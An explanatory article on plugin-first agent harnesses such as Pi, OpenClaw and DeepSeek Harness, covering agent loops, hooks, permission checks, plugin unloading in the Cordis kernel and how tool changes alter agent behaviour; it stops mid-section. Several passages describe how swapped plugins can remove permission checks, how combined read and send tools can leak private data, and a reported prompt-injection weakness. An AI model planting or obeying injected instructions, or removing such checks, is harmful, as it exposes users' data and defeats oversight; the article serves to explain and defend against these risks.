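# Open-source agent harnesses built from plugins, and what they mean for safety

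## What is an agent harness, and what makes one plugin-first?

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets the model act. It gives the model tools, such as those for reading files or running commands. It also keeps a record of the work so far, enforces limits, and calls the model repeatedly until the task ends. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor are well-known harnesses for writing software. Older papers often call this layer a "scaffold".

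Many harnesses are open source, so anyone may read, change and share the code. Many of these also accept plugins, which are separately written packages that add or replace parts of the harness. In a plugin-first harness, the main parts are plugins, so users can replace them without editing the harness's source code. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a plugin-first harness, DeepSeek Harness, in August 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, lets users replace some of its main parts this way.

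A plugin-first design matters for safety because the harness also holds the permission checks, the log and often the sandbox, which limits what a running program can read, write or reach. Someone who can swap any part of the harness can, in principle, swap those too.

### Why a model needs a harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a command that deletes a file, but another program has to run it. The model also keeps nothing between calls, so if a task takes twenty calls, a program has to store what happened and send it back each time. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the minimum harness as memory that carries state across calls and tools that act on the environment, with a loop as its most basic form.

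Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run (the opening instructions and tool definitions) and "harness" for the program that then runs it. Gertler and colleagues don't make this distinction, because real harnesses keep reassembling those materials during a run. They divide the combined layer into eight parts: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checking and logging, and handling of retries and timeouts. The layer excludes the model's weights, its training data, and whatever the agent works on, such as a codebase. The boundary between harness and model is a little blurred, because developers train some models together with a particular harness.

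### One turn of the loop

Suppose a test fails for the function that adds up a basket in an online shop's code. A programmer opens a coding agent in the project folder and asks it to fix the problem. Pi, a small open-source harness by Mario Zechner, has a loop simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The harness begins by building the context, the full text the model receives. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, prints all of Pi's standard instructions, which fit on half a page. They list four tools, for reading files, running shell commands, editing files, and writing files. Pi then adds any project instructions from a file named AGENTS.md, followed by the programmer's request. According to Real Python's *Pi*, the instructions and tool definitions total fewer than 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read.

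Next the harness calls the model. The reply contains a sentence or two of text and a structured request to call the shell tool with the command that runs the basket test.

The harness now checks the request before anything happens on the programmer's machine. It confirms that the arguments fit the tool's declared format, and Pi returns a detailed error when they do not. A permission check also belongs at this point. The harness can allow the action, refuse it, or stop at an approval gate and ask a person. Pi ships without such a gate. Pi's *There are many agent harnesses but this one is yours* lists "No permission popups" among its deliberate omissions and suggests that users use a container or build their own confirmation step.

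The harness then runs the command and adds the output to the record, which now shows that the test returned a total of 20 instead of the expected 30. Because the model's reply contained a tool request, the loop repeats. Over the following turns, the model outputs requests to read the source file, edit the line that skips the last item, and run the test again. The test passes, and the model writes a short summary with no tool request, so the loop ends.

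In outline:

```
record = [instructions, project_notes, user_request]
while True:
    context = build_context(record)
    reply = call_model(context, tool_descriptions)
    record.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_requests:
        break
    for request in reply.tool_requests:
        result = run_tool(request) if permitted(request) else "refused"
        record.append(result)
```

Larger harnesses add much more code around these lines, but the cycle stays recognisable. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. OpenClaw runs the turns of a session one after another so that they cannot race. The stopping rule varies more. Zechner never found a use for a step limit, so Pi's basic loop has none and continues until a reply contains no tool request. OpenClaw aborts a run after 48 hours by default, and its built-in loop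 pauses that timer while an approval is pending.

`permitted` appears once in the outline. If the developer leaves it out of the loop, every request goes straight to the tool unless something outside the loop blocks it.

### Tools, plugins, skills, hooks and MCP servers

Developers extend a harness with five kinds of component. Their names overlap in everyday use, but the difference that matters for safety is where each one runs.

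| Component | What it is | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that the model can ask the harness to run | The harness starts it; the work may happen inside the harness, in a child process or on another machine |
| Plugin | A separately written package that adds or replaces a part of the harness | Usually as code inside the harness |
| Skill | A package of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts | The instructions are text that the model reads; a script runs only when the agent runs it with a tool |
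| Hook | An action that the harness triggers at a set point in the loop, such as just before a tool runs | Inside the harness in some products, in a separate process in others |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard | In another process, on the same machine or a remote one |

A tool needs a name, a description for the model, a format for its arguments and a function to run. The software-development agent OpenHands has a typed tool system that validates each action before executing it and returns the result in a declared format too.

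Code that runs inside the harness has the widest reach. Pi's plugins, called extensions, run in the same process as Pi, with the same operating-system permissions. Pi's *Extensions* warns that extensions can inspect prompts, tool calls, files, credentials and session history, and advises users to load them only from sources they trust.

The model may or may not follow a skill's instructions, such as to run the tests before it finishes. Gertler and colleagues likewise write that standing instructions in general are context that the model sees, and that a check that must always happen needs a hook or some other control outside the model's discretion.

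Hooks supply that kind of control. In Pi, a handler for the `tool_call` event can change a request or block it. OpenClaw's equivalent is `before_tool_call`. If one handler blocks a call, later handlers do not run, and a handler that returns "do not block" cannot lift an earlier block. Both systems run the handler inside the harness. Anthropic defines hooks in Claude Code as shell commands, web endpoints or prompts to a model, so the checking code can run in a separate process. Docker's *Hooks* describes shell commands that log, validate or refuse tool calls in Docker's agent. Hermes Agent, from the AI developer Nous Research, includes a kind of hook that runs in-process. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* states that the hook's Python file runs with the gateway's own access to credentials and tools, with no sandbox and no prompt at first use. A hook may therefore improve security or weaken it,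 depending on who wrote it.

An MCP server runs outside the harness process. Pi can start one with a command or connect to one at a web address. Running separately gives limited protection, because a server that the harness starts on the user's computer can ordinarily access whatever the user can, and the server's output still enters the model's context. Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive, but Pi passes those labels on without verifying them.

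Vendors use the word "plugin" loosely. OpenHands applies it to a bundle of skills, hooks, MCP servers, agents and commands, much of which need not be code inside the harness. Rotifer's developers connected their product to DeepSeek Harness without running any of their own code inside it. They used four skill files and two lines of configuration, which switch on the skill loader and MCP server bridge that DeepSeek already ships. Below, unless otherwise noted, "plugin" means a package that runs inside the harness.

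### From fixed tools to a replaceable loop

Harness designs differ in how many lines of the outline above an outsider can change.

At the closed end, the developers write the tools into the source code and offer no way to add others. A tool registry is slightly more open. The harness keeps a list of tools that other code can add to, and `run_tool` looks up tools in that list. The loop, the context and the permission check stay the same.

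Pi and OpenCode, another open-source coding harness, go much further. Each runs its own loop and lets plugins attach hooks around it. Pi's plugins can add tools and model providers, filter the messages before each model call, rewrite tool results and take over the built-in MCP support. A Pi handler that runs at the end of a turn can also keep the loop from stopping by requesting one more model call. An OpenCode plugin can add, override or remove tools, models, skills and MCP servers. It can rewrite the instructions, messages and tool list just before each model call in the loop, and can answer a pending permission request. It can also change whether and when OpenCode retries a failed model call, but OpenCode controls how it carries out the retry and the order of steps in the loop.

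OpenHands is one of the harnesses with replaceable interfaces. An interface is a fixed description of what a part must do, and any code that meets the description can serve as that part. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes an interface for the workspace that lets the same agent run on a laptop or in a remote container with minimal code changes. Developers can also change much of how an OpenHands agent behaves by writing a new Python class that builds on an existing one.

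OpenClaw is harder to classify because it has hooks around its loop and also lets a plugin supply the inner part of the loop. OpenClaw's *Agent harness plugins* uses "agent harness" more narrowly than most people do, to mean the low-level executor of a single turn that OpenClaw has already prepared. The available executors include OpenClaw's own and one that hands the turn to OpenAI's Codex. OpenClaw sets the model, session file, workspace, sandbox and tool policy before the executor starts, although an executor can declare under a narrow contract that it enforces tool policy itself. OpenClaw labels this extension point experimental and restricts it to plugins that ship with the product or that the operator trusts.

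A harness needs rules for failure even if plugins can replace only part of its loop. According to the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Agent harness plugins*, when a plugin's executor has claimed a turn and then fails, OpenClaw reports the failure and does not replay the turn on its built-in executor. A replay could repeat side effects, such as sending the same message twice.

DeepSeek Harness is at the open end of the range. DeepSeek says that models, tools, skills, sessions, sandboxes, storage, loops, scheduling and the user interface are all plugins that a developer can select or swap in configuration. noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a reading of the source code three days after its release, confirms this for the agent loop, which a developer can replace by changing an entry in a configuration file. In OpenHands, noze notes, a programmer has to extend a class hierarchy to get the same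 freedom.

Much of the practical difference is in how much work it takes to change the loop. Anyone with the source code of an open harness could always rewrite its loop, but they then had to maintain a private copy. Making the change through a configuration entry avoids most of that work. It also makes the change easy to overlook, because the program behaves differently under the same name and version.

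### How common each design is

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) is the widest survey so far, covering 70 publicly available agent projects. Hu found them through keyword searches, references in earlier papers and leads from projects already on the list, and closed the list on 23 March 2026. Projects normally needed at least about 500 lines of code to qualify. Sixty-seven are open-source repositories. For the other three, Hu relied on public evidence, which for Claude Code meant a leaked copy of the source.

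AI agents helped to navigate each repository, following a fixed protocol of 14 topics, and human researchers made the final classifications. The team then audited 15 of the projects. The auditors agreed with 94% of the original entries before any discussion. Each project received one label for its tool system:

| Tool system | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit registry | 24 | 34.3% |
| Built mainly around MCP | 10 | 14.3% |
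| Hard-coded tools | 8 | 11.4% |
| Functions that the programmer marks as tools in the code | 7 | 10.0% |
| Full plugin ecosystem | 7 | 10.0% |
| Configuration files or a special-purpose language | 6 | 8.6% |
| "Enterprise" management with security and policy controls | 6 | 8.6% |
| Tools delegated to outside services or agents | 2 | 2.9% |

A plain registry was thus more than three times as common as a full plugin system, which Hu defines as having versions, dependencies and loading at run time. The 10% figure probably understates how many projects accept plugins. OpenClaw and OpenHands, for example, are both labelled "enterprise", but both have plugins in some sense of the word. Hu did not attempt a complete census, so the percentages describe this collection of projects and not the whole field. Hu has also kept the project-by-project records internal.

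The counts also don't show how many harnesses had a replaceable loop, because the label covers only tools. They were made nearly five months before DeepSeek Harness, which is the most open version of the design and is backed by a large AI company.

### Why developers want replaceable parts

One reason to make the model part replaceable is to let users choose their model. Companies that sell access to models use similar but incompatible interfaces. Zechner found, for example, that Mistral expects a different name for the setting that limits the length of a reply, and that several providers reject fields that OpenAI accepts. A replaceable model part handles these differences, so a user can switch from one company's model to another's, or to an open-weight model on their own hardware, and keep the rest of the setup. Pi also allows a switch in the middle of a session. It converts the first model's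 visible reasoning into ordinary tagged text for the second, which Zechner describes as best-effort.

Plugins also help researchers study how a harness affects benchmark scores. A score depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can account for much of it. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The two products differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the gap. If the tools, the context builder and the loop are separate plugins, an experimenter can change one and keep the others fixed. DeepSeek includes a minimal mode for comparing models, with only a shell tool and a file editor.

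The remaining motive is to make the harness fit local work. Zechner wrote Pi partly because he was annoyed that Claude Code's instructions and tools changed with every release, which upset established routines. He also objected to other harnesses adding text to the context without showing it to the user. An organisation may have its own rules to enforce. The sample plugins in OpenCode's documentation include one that removes every model above a certain price and one that strips a company secret out of prompts before OpenCode stores them. Both are safeguards, but they rely on the same access to models and prompts that a hostile plugin would use.

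## How does a harness work when every part of it is a plugin?

DeepSeek Harness runs its plugins, including the agent loop, on Cordis, a small kernel that loads and removes plugins and tracks the dependencies between them. Cordis has no agent capabilities of its own.

DeepSeek released version 0.1 on 13 August 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. In the README, DeepSeek describes the project as a developer preview and warns that updates will break compatibility. New versions have followed every few weeks. Version 0.2, with a desktop app for macOS and Windows, came out on 29 September (IT Home, 2026). By 16 November, the newest preview on GitHub was 0.2.2-rc.3 ("rc" means release candidate), according to a guide by Starry Hope (2026). The default download on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, was still 0.2.2-rc.1.

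By DeepSeek's count, 1.54 million people used the harness on 4 November. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) compares that with about 271,000 a day in late September. DeepSeek counted only people who used its own model service, so the figure leaves out anyone who connected another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own hardware. As a rough outside check, npm recorded 853,405 downloads in the week of 3 November, according to *DeepSeek Harness Keeps Uploading Your Sessions After You Turn Telemetry Off* (2026). However, one person can download a package many times, and users of the desktop app may not need npm.

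DeepSeek also reported usage of about 92 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60 million per user. Much of that is probably the same record resent with every model call. When Starry Hope asked for a small plugin that shows desktop notifications, the job took six minutes, used 8.7 million tokens, and cost about seven cents.

### The 56 services

The Chinese AI news outlet Jiqizhixin (2026) counted more than 230 packages in the repository at launch. The plugins in these packages work together through services, which are named sets of functions that one plugin supplies and others use. For instance, the agent loop calls a model through the `ctx.llm` service.

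DeepSeek publishes a table of these services and gives each a label. On 16 August, noze counted 56 rows:

| Label | Rows | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seam | 26 | DeepSeek intends other people to extend or replace this part | `ctx.llm`, which calls models |
| Core | 29 | DeepSeek does not offer this part as an extension point | `ctx.sessions`, the session log; `ctx.tools`, which registers and runs tools |
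| Bundle | 1 | The agent loop, which comes with the base bundle and is replaceable | `ctx.agentLoop` |

More than half of the services are therefore core, but a core service can still be a plugin. The slogan "Everything is a plugin" describes how DeepSeek packages the code, while the labels show which parts it wants outsiders to replace. A walkthrough of the architecture on the developer site Habr lists tool registries and session persistence among the plugins, and the table labels both core. The label shouldn't be read as a restriction, since the ordinary way to change the configuration, as Habr describes it, also applies to core services.

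DeepSeek has changed its extension points at least once since August. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026) lists "standardized plugin extension points" among the changes. There seems to be no newer count of the table, so the split between seams and core may have changed.

A complete seam normally has a definition of the service, a plugin that provides it, and something that uses it. For example, when the model uses a tool to read files, the tool calls the file service, and the provider behind that service can be the user's own disk or a remote sandbox. A developer can swap one provider for the other without changing the tool that the model sees.

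Outsiders have begun to use these plugin interfaces for larger changes. When the record grows too long, DeepSeek Harness by default has a model summarise it, a step known as compaction. *AgentFrame v3 · 先明 (Xianming)* describes a plugin that replaces this step with its own memory system but keeps the same interface. Such a plugin has considerable influence because it determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see.

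### A request on its way through the plugins

In the earlier example of the online shop's failing basket test, DeepSeek Harness's loop plugin starts a turn and takes in the programmer's request. Other plugins supply the instructions and the tool descriptions, and the loop passes everything to the model service. DeepSeek uses "step" for one model request together with the tool calls it produces and their results. A turn can contain any number of steps.

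When the model's reply includes a call to run the test command, the call first passes through a pre-execution stage and the permission rules. The shell provider then runs the command, a post-execution stage follows, and the harness writes the result to the session log.

Plugins can attach to the stages before and after execution. One might reject the command, another might time it, and a third might remove a password from the output. Plugins can also rewrite the text that goes to the model, reject a whole step or stop the turn. The single `permitted` check in the earlier outline is therefore spread over several packages, possibly by different authors, and a reviewer has to know which packages are active to know what the check does.

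### Selecting the loop in a configuration file

A running copy of the harness is a tree of plugins, and configuration files determine what is in the tree. Each row names a package and gives the row an id. DeepSeek's base file has 451 lines, and four of them select the agent loop. In simplified form, with a placeholder for the package name, the entry looks like this:

```yaml
- insert:
    - id: agent-loop
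      name: 'package-that-implements-the-loop'
```

This is the row that a developer changes to replace the loop.

The harness starts from an empty tree and adds the bundles listed in the user's profile, which is a named setup such as `web` or `headless`. It then applies patches from the profile's own patch file, from a patch file in the harness's home folder, and finally from the command line. Later layers can replace rows from earlier ones, so you can't tell from DeepSeek's published base file alone which loop or permission plugin a particular copy is running. The command `dsh --profile web --dump-config` prints the combined tree for the web profile.

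A patch can take six actions on an existing row: `config`, `disabled`, `inject`, `intercept`, `isolate` and `group`. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) describes what most of these do in Cordis. Two of the three authors work at DeepSeek, and Cui leads the harness project.

- `config` hands the plugin new settings. The plugin can compare them with the old ones and reload only if the difference matters.
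- `disabled` unloads the plugin, or loads it again when the user clears the setting.
- `isolate` connects the plugin to a separate copy of a service, such as a test database in place of the real one.
- `intercept` attaches conditions to the use of a service. An operator could limit one plugin to reading a database that others may also change. It takes effect without a reload.

The remaining names match other terms in Cordis. A plugin lists the services it needs under `inject`, and a group is a list of rows that Cordis loads together.

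### Four modes

DeepSeek supplies four ready-made modes. Each mode is a configuration that sets which plugins and instructions a session starts with.

Standard mode has the full set of tools. In code mode, which DeepSeek also calls "programmatic tool calling" (PTC), the model writes a short program that makes several rounds of tool calls. For the basket repair, one program could find every file that uses the faulty function and run the tests for each. In standard mode, the same work might take a separate model call for each round.

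AI Central's *The Dark Horse Platform* reports that DeepSeek used minimal mode, its stripped-down setup for comparing models, to get the agent scores it published for V4-Flash in July. The model had two tools in that mode, so the scores may not carry over to standard mode.

Creator mode is for changing the harness itself. The agent can inspect the running system, test new plugins in memory and combine plugins into new modes. IT Home reported that since version 0.2, plugins the agent writes this way take effect at once and stay installed. Starry Hope's notification plugin came from this mode and began working without a restart.

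### How Cordis removes a plugin

Removing a plugin from a running program is harder than adding one, because the plugin may have registered tools, opened files or changed settings, all of which must be undone. Many programs avoid the problem by restarting. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, all extensions share a process, and removing one that contains executable code means restarting that process for every extension. Shi and colleagues found such code in 87 of the 100 most-installed extensions in June 2026. If a harness restarts in the middle of a long task, it can lose open connections and unfinished work.

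Cordis instead requires each change to come with its own undo function, which Shi and colleagues call an inverse. Write γ for the state before a change and δ for the state after it. The change returns δ together with an inverse u, and the inverse has to satisfy

u(δ) = γ.

As the plugin loads, Cordis combines these inverses into one function, φ. At first φ is the identity, which changes nothing. Each new inverse u turns φ into φ∘u, which means "apply u, then the old φ". After n changes,

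φ = u₁∘u₂∘…∘uₙ,

so removal runs the newest inverse first and the oldest last. This is the usual rule for undoing two operations in a row, (g∘f)⁻¹ = f⁻¹∘g⁻¹. If f happened first and g second, the undo must begin with g.

The order matters even in small cases. Suppose a plugin raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60 and later to 90. Its inverses are "set to 30" and "set to 60". Running the newest inverse first returns the timeout to 60 and then to the original 30. Running the oldest first would leave the timeout at 60, a value the plugin set, even after the plugin was removed. A plugin supplies each inverse when it makes the change because the value to restore is available only then.

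Undoing a plugin's changes is harder when several plugins are active. Suppose plugin A raises the timeout from 30 to 60, plugin B then raises it to 90, and the user removes only A. A's inverse sets the timeout back to 30, which wipes out B's change. The proofs by Shi and colleagues therefore require that changes by different plugins to a shared service give the same result in either order. Two plugins that add tools with different names to a list meet this requirement, but two that overwrite the same number do not.

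Cordis checks neither of these conditions while it runs. Plugin developers must write inverses that reverse their changes, and developers of shared services must design them so that the order of changes does not matter. If an inverse does nothing, Cordis still runs it and treats the plugin as removed. Cordis also has no record of changes that a plugin makes by bypassing it, for example by calling the operating system directly. The undo mechanism therefore helps careful developers clean up but does not protect against hostile ones. Shi and colleagues recommend a separate sandbox for that.

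### Switching plugins on and off as services change

Each plugin declares the services it needs, so a plugin that needs the tool service has the line `inject = ["tools"]`. Cordis keeps a table of available services and activates a plugin only when every service it declared is in the table. Cordis checks again whenever the table changes. It deactivates the plugin if one of those services is gone and reactivates it when the service returns.

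Suppose a reporting plugin uses a database, and the user removes the plugin that supplies it. Cordis marks the database plugin as unloading, so that no other plugin starts to rely on it. Because the reporting plugin depends on the database, it begins its own clean-up, during which it can still use the database, perhaps to save a half-written report. Cordis runs the database plugin's inverses only after the reporting plugin has finished. If the user then installs another database plugin, the reporting plugin restarts automatically.

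Cordis gives every plugin instance a number that it never reuses. Replacing a supplier therefore causes the plugins that depend on it to reload, even if the new service is identical to the old one. But if a supplier overwrites its own service in place, the number stays the same and the dependent plugins do not reload.

Shi and colleagues prove more generally that once the harness has settled, it is in the same state as a fresh copy started from the final configuration, whatever the user added, removed or swapped along the way. Besides the conditions on inverses, the proof assumes that every plugin supplies all the services it declares and that none fails while loading. If these assumptions hold, an inspector can use the final configuration to find out what is loaded, without the history of changes. The result covers only the harness's internal state, not messages that a plugin sent before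 the user removed it.

### Replacing code while the harness runs

Cordis can also load a new version of a plugin's code without a restart. Shi and colleagues describe this hot replacement mainly as a development aid. When a source file changes, Cordis finds the loaded plugins that depend on it, directly or through other files. It backs up the old modules and unloads each affected plugin by running its inverses. Then it loads the new code and starts the plugin with the same settings. Changes to a few modules still require a full restart.

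If any of the new code fails to load, perhaps because of a typo, Cordis restores the old modules and restarts all the affected plugins from them, including those whose new versions had loaded properly. So the harness does not end up with a mixture of old and new code.

The rollback covers errors that occur during the replacement, such as one caused by a missing bracket in a new agent loop. A new version that loads without errors stays in place even if it then behaves badly, as an agent loop with a missing permission check would.

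### What unloading cannot undo

The limits of the method are easiest to see in a plugin that lets an agent look up the shop's orders. When it loads, it connects to the order database, registers a tool and emails the staff to tell them about it:

```js
export const name = "order-lookup";
export const inject = ["tools"];

export function apply(ctx) {
  ctx.effect(() => {
    const connection = openOrderDatabase();
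    return () => connection.close();       // the inverse
  });
  ctx.tools.register(lookUpOrder);         // Cordis removes this on unload
  sendEmail(staff, "The agent can now look up orders.");
}
```

When the user unloads the plugin, Cordis removes the tool and then closes the connection. The email stays in the staff's inboxes.

Shi and colleagues explain the difference using the term "system boundary". A location is inside the boundary if the system alone can change it and can also restore its earlier state. If either condition fails, the location is outside, and Cordis neither tracks nor reverses what happens there. The list of tools and the harness's record of the open connection are inside. The staff's inboxes are outside, because the harness does not control them and cannot take back a delivered message.

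The boundary depends on the location, not the type of storage. A scratch file in a private folder can be inside the boundary, but a file that other programs read or write is outside it. So the shop's source code is outside whenever the programmer's own editor works on the same files. Unloading the file-editing plugin would not restore the line the agent changed in the basket function.

A single connection can also have effects both inside and outside the harness. Opening it creates a record inside the harness, which Cordis can remove, but the data sent through it goes outside. If the plugin had deleted an order through its database connection, closing the connection would not restore the order. Many actions people want from agents, such as sending messages, buying things and publishing code, also leave effects outside the harness.

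Automatic reloading can also repeat side effects, because the code in `apply` runs every time the plugin becomes active. The staff receive a second email if the tool service disappears and returns, or if a hot replacement fails and Cordis restarts the old version. OpenClaw's rule against replaying a failed turn, described earlier, deals with the same risk.

Shi and colleagues discuss two partial remedies. One is to delay the outside action until the state that led to it is certain to last. The harness could hold the email in a queue until the plugin has loaded and the user has confirmed they want to keep it. This prevents some mistakes, but an agent often needs a reply before it can continue, and once the harness sends the email, the problem is the same as before.

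The other remedy is compensation, a later action that repairs the damage well enough for the purpose. Shi and colleagues give the examples of deleting a file that the system created and refunding a charge. The order plugin could send the staff a correction, although they would already have read the first email. A system can run compensating actions in reverse order, just like inverses, but the proofs no longer apply automatically, because "well enough" is a looser standard than restoring the earlier state. Someone has to decide what counts as repaired for each kind of action and then check again that actions by different plugins do not interfere.

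### Evidence from practice

The main evidence that Cordis works in practice comes from Koishi, an open-source chatbot framework that runs on it. Over four years, outside developers have written more than 4,000 plugins for Koishi. Some connect it to messaging services or databases, and others add features for users. Bot operators routinely switch plugins off from a web console, and Koishi reverses the plugins' effects without a restart. When an operator changes the storage plugin, only the plugins that depend on storage reload. Koishi is a fair test of the dependency system because plugin developers often coordinate only on the service that connects their code.

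Shi and colleagues present Koishi only as evidence that the approach can work and that people adopt it. Koishi is one community working in one programming language, and nobody has compared it with a similar system built in another way. They leave the approach's runtime overhead and its effect on programmers' productivity for later study. The case study also doesn't report how many of the 4,000 plugins clean up properly after themselves, which would be the most useful number for judging a method that relies on plugin authors to write correct inverses.

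Koishi also runs version 3 of Cordis, while the paper describes version 4. The two share a basic model, but version 4 refines how Cordis handles changes and has a redesigned loader, the part that reads the configuration and performs hot replacement. Koishi's four years of use are therefore weaker evidence for those parts.

DeepSeek Harness has a much shorter record. On 7 November, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported complaints from plugin developers that upgrades broke their plugins and could stop the harness from starting. In Shi and colleagues' model, a plugin that fails while loading stays off and the plugins beside it keep running, so a harness that won't start is worse than the model predicts.

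One possible cause is that the formal condition for activating a plugin requires only that a service with the right name exists. If an upgrade changes how the service behaves but keeps its name, an old plugin still activates and may then fail. In response to the complaints, Cui said that the team was improving upgrades and version compatibility, and that an official plugin marketplace was on the way.

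## How does changing the tools or the loop change what an agent can do?

Changing a plugin can let an agent do something new, or it can make the agent more or less likely to do something it could already do. To keep the two effects apart, it helps to write down what makes up an agent. A configuration is

c = (model, loop, tools, context builder, permission rules),

where the context builder is the code that assembles the text for each model call. Running a configuration produces a sequence of actions, such as reading the basket file, editing a line and running the test. The possible behaviours of c, written B(c), are all the action sequences that c can produce on a given computer.

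*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, similarly defines the harness as three procedures. One selects what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and one ends the run. The five-part version lists tools and permission rules separately because people often change one without the other.

### Possible actions and likely actions

Adding a tool enlarges B(c). If the programmer in the online shop example adds a tool that publishes the website, the agent can still carry out all the old sequences, plus many new ones that include publishing. It is safest to count a sequence as possible whenever the loop, tools and permission rules allow it, even if the model is unlikely to produce it, because models pick their outputs by probability and few outputs have a probability of exactly zero.

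The new tool also changes how likely the other actions are. At each step, the probabilities of all the model's possible outputs add up to 1, so if the publishing tool gets 5%, the others together lose 5 percentage points. The tool's description is also part of the context, so it can change the relative probabilities of the old actions even if the model never calls the tool. For example, if the description includes "use this after every successful fix", the model might run fewer tests first.

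Harnesses differ greatly in the length of the standard instructions and tool definitions they send to the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness whose only tool is a shell.

An agent can have the tools to do something and still rarely do it. Goose, an open-source harness, has a shell that can read any text file but no separate tool for reading text. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 261 Goose runs with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The model called tools that did not exist 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for a file reader. It made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a file reader. Other models in Goose used the shell.

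Removing a tool may change little if another tool can do the same job. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another. Both times, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual result on 45 hard coding tasks. For the same reason, removing a tool for safety may not prevent the agent from doing what the tool allowed. DeepSeek's minimal mode has no search tool, according to the blog post *Trying the New DeepSeek Harness*, but it has a shell, and a shell with internet access can fetch web pages.

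### Tools that are harmless alone

If the shop's agent can read private files but can't send anything out, the worst it can do with the customer list is show it to the programmer and, if the model is remote, to the company that runs the model. A different agent that can post to the web but can only read public pages might post something embarrassing, but it has no customer data to leak.

An agent with one tool that reads a customer list and another that posts text can read the list in one step and post it in the next. The result of the first call is added to the context, which the model uses to write the second call. The data can leak this way even if neither tool was built to leak data and both work exactly as their developers intended.

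The leak could be accidental. For example, an agent stuck on an error might ask for help on a public forum and paste in a log that contains customers' addresses. The leak could also come from an attack, in which someone plants an instruction in text the agent will read. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported weakness in a connection between Cursor and the database service Supabase. Text written by users passed through the same process as trusted commands, so instructions in that text could take effect with the agent's authority over the database.

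The number of paths by which private data can leave through an agent's tools is the number of tools that read private data multiplied by the number that send data out. Four reading tools and three sending tools make 12 paths, and one more sending tool adds four. Some sending tools are easy to miss. For example, a tool that only fetches web pages can send data, because the address it requests can contain text from a private file.

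A permission rule that checks each call separately may allow both the file read and the post that together leak the customer list. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a research agent that searches and reads freely but needs the user's approval to upload a file or submit a form. Requiring approval would stop the post if the user notices what it contains. Unloading the file-reading plugin halfway through the run would not help, because the customer list would already be in the record.

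### What starts a run

In most of the harnesses described so far, a run starts when a person types a request. In DeepSeek's "Super-agent", a prototype from 31 October 2026 that runs on DeepSeek Harness, a permanent session called the router instead reads incoming messages and starts a separate worker session for each task. A monitor called Watchdog supervises the system from outside, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel*.

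Clubic's *Plus besoin de solliciter l'IA à chaque étape* explains that the public prototype of DeepSeek's Super-agent acts only when an authorised team member asks or when the team has written a rule that lets it step in. The version DeepSeek uses internally reads developers' group chats and tries to reproduce every reported problem in the background. It submits a fix if it finds a simple one and otherwise stays silent. Two levels of filtering pick out the messages worth acting on, according to HK01's *DeepSeek發佈Super-agent設計探索 AI指揮AI 智能體*. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Super-agent can follow developers' group chats and suggest fixes "without being summoned", which describes the internal version better than the public one.

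The new start condition needs no new tools, but it adds sequences to B(c) that begin with a remark nobody meant as an instruction. DeepSeek's engineers tested the design on simulated chats of about 300 messages, of which about 20 were requests for work. In those chats, an agent that considers every message has about 15 times as many possible starting points as one that waits for a request. Anyone who can write in the chat may also be able to start a run.

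A bad start could have serious consequences because Super-agent runs in the cloud and controls developers' own computers through a small program on each. DeepSeek's engineers warn that attackers who broke into the agent's servers, or manipulated it with planted text, could take over every connected machine. The engineers are still looking for a way to let the agent use developers' passwords and keys without reading them.

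### The loop's other decisions

A loop plugin can change the start of a run, what the model sees, and when the harness retries, delegates work, asks a person or stops.

What the model sees matters most in long runs, when the full record no longer fits in its context window. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the record. With Qwen3.8-27B, running out of room ended 11 of 45 runs on Liu and Han's hard tasks, although the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too. Shortening also has risks. In 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the harness Nanobot, Yao and colleagues found that a notice about shortening had replaced a tool's result before the result reached the model. In one of these runs, the model repeatedly read the same source code in small pieces and did not start writing its fix until the 46th request. Shortening could also remove a user's warning not to touch the live website.

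Retry rules determine how a run continues after something goes wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared failures of the same model on the same task in different harnesses. Models began nearly all the repairs themselves, so recovery usually depended on whether the harness gave them a usable error message. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was repeating an edit request with the same required field missing. When the output limit cuts a model's reply short, Pi ends the run, while the agent framework openJiuwen asks the model to continue. openJiuwen rescued 100 runs this way, 48 of which earned at least some credit.

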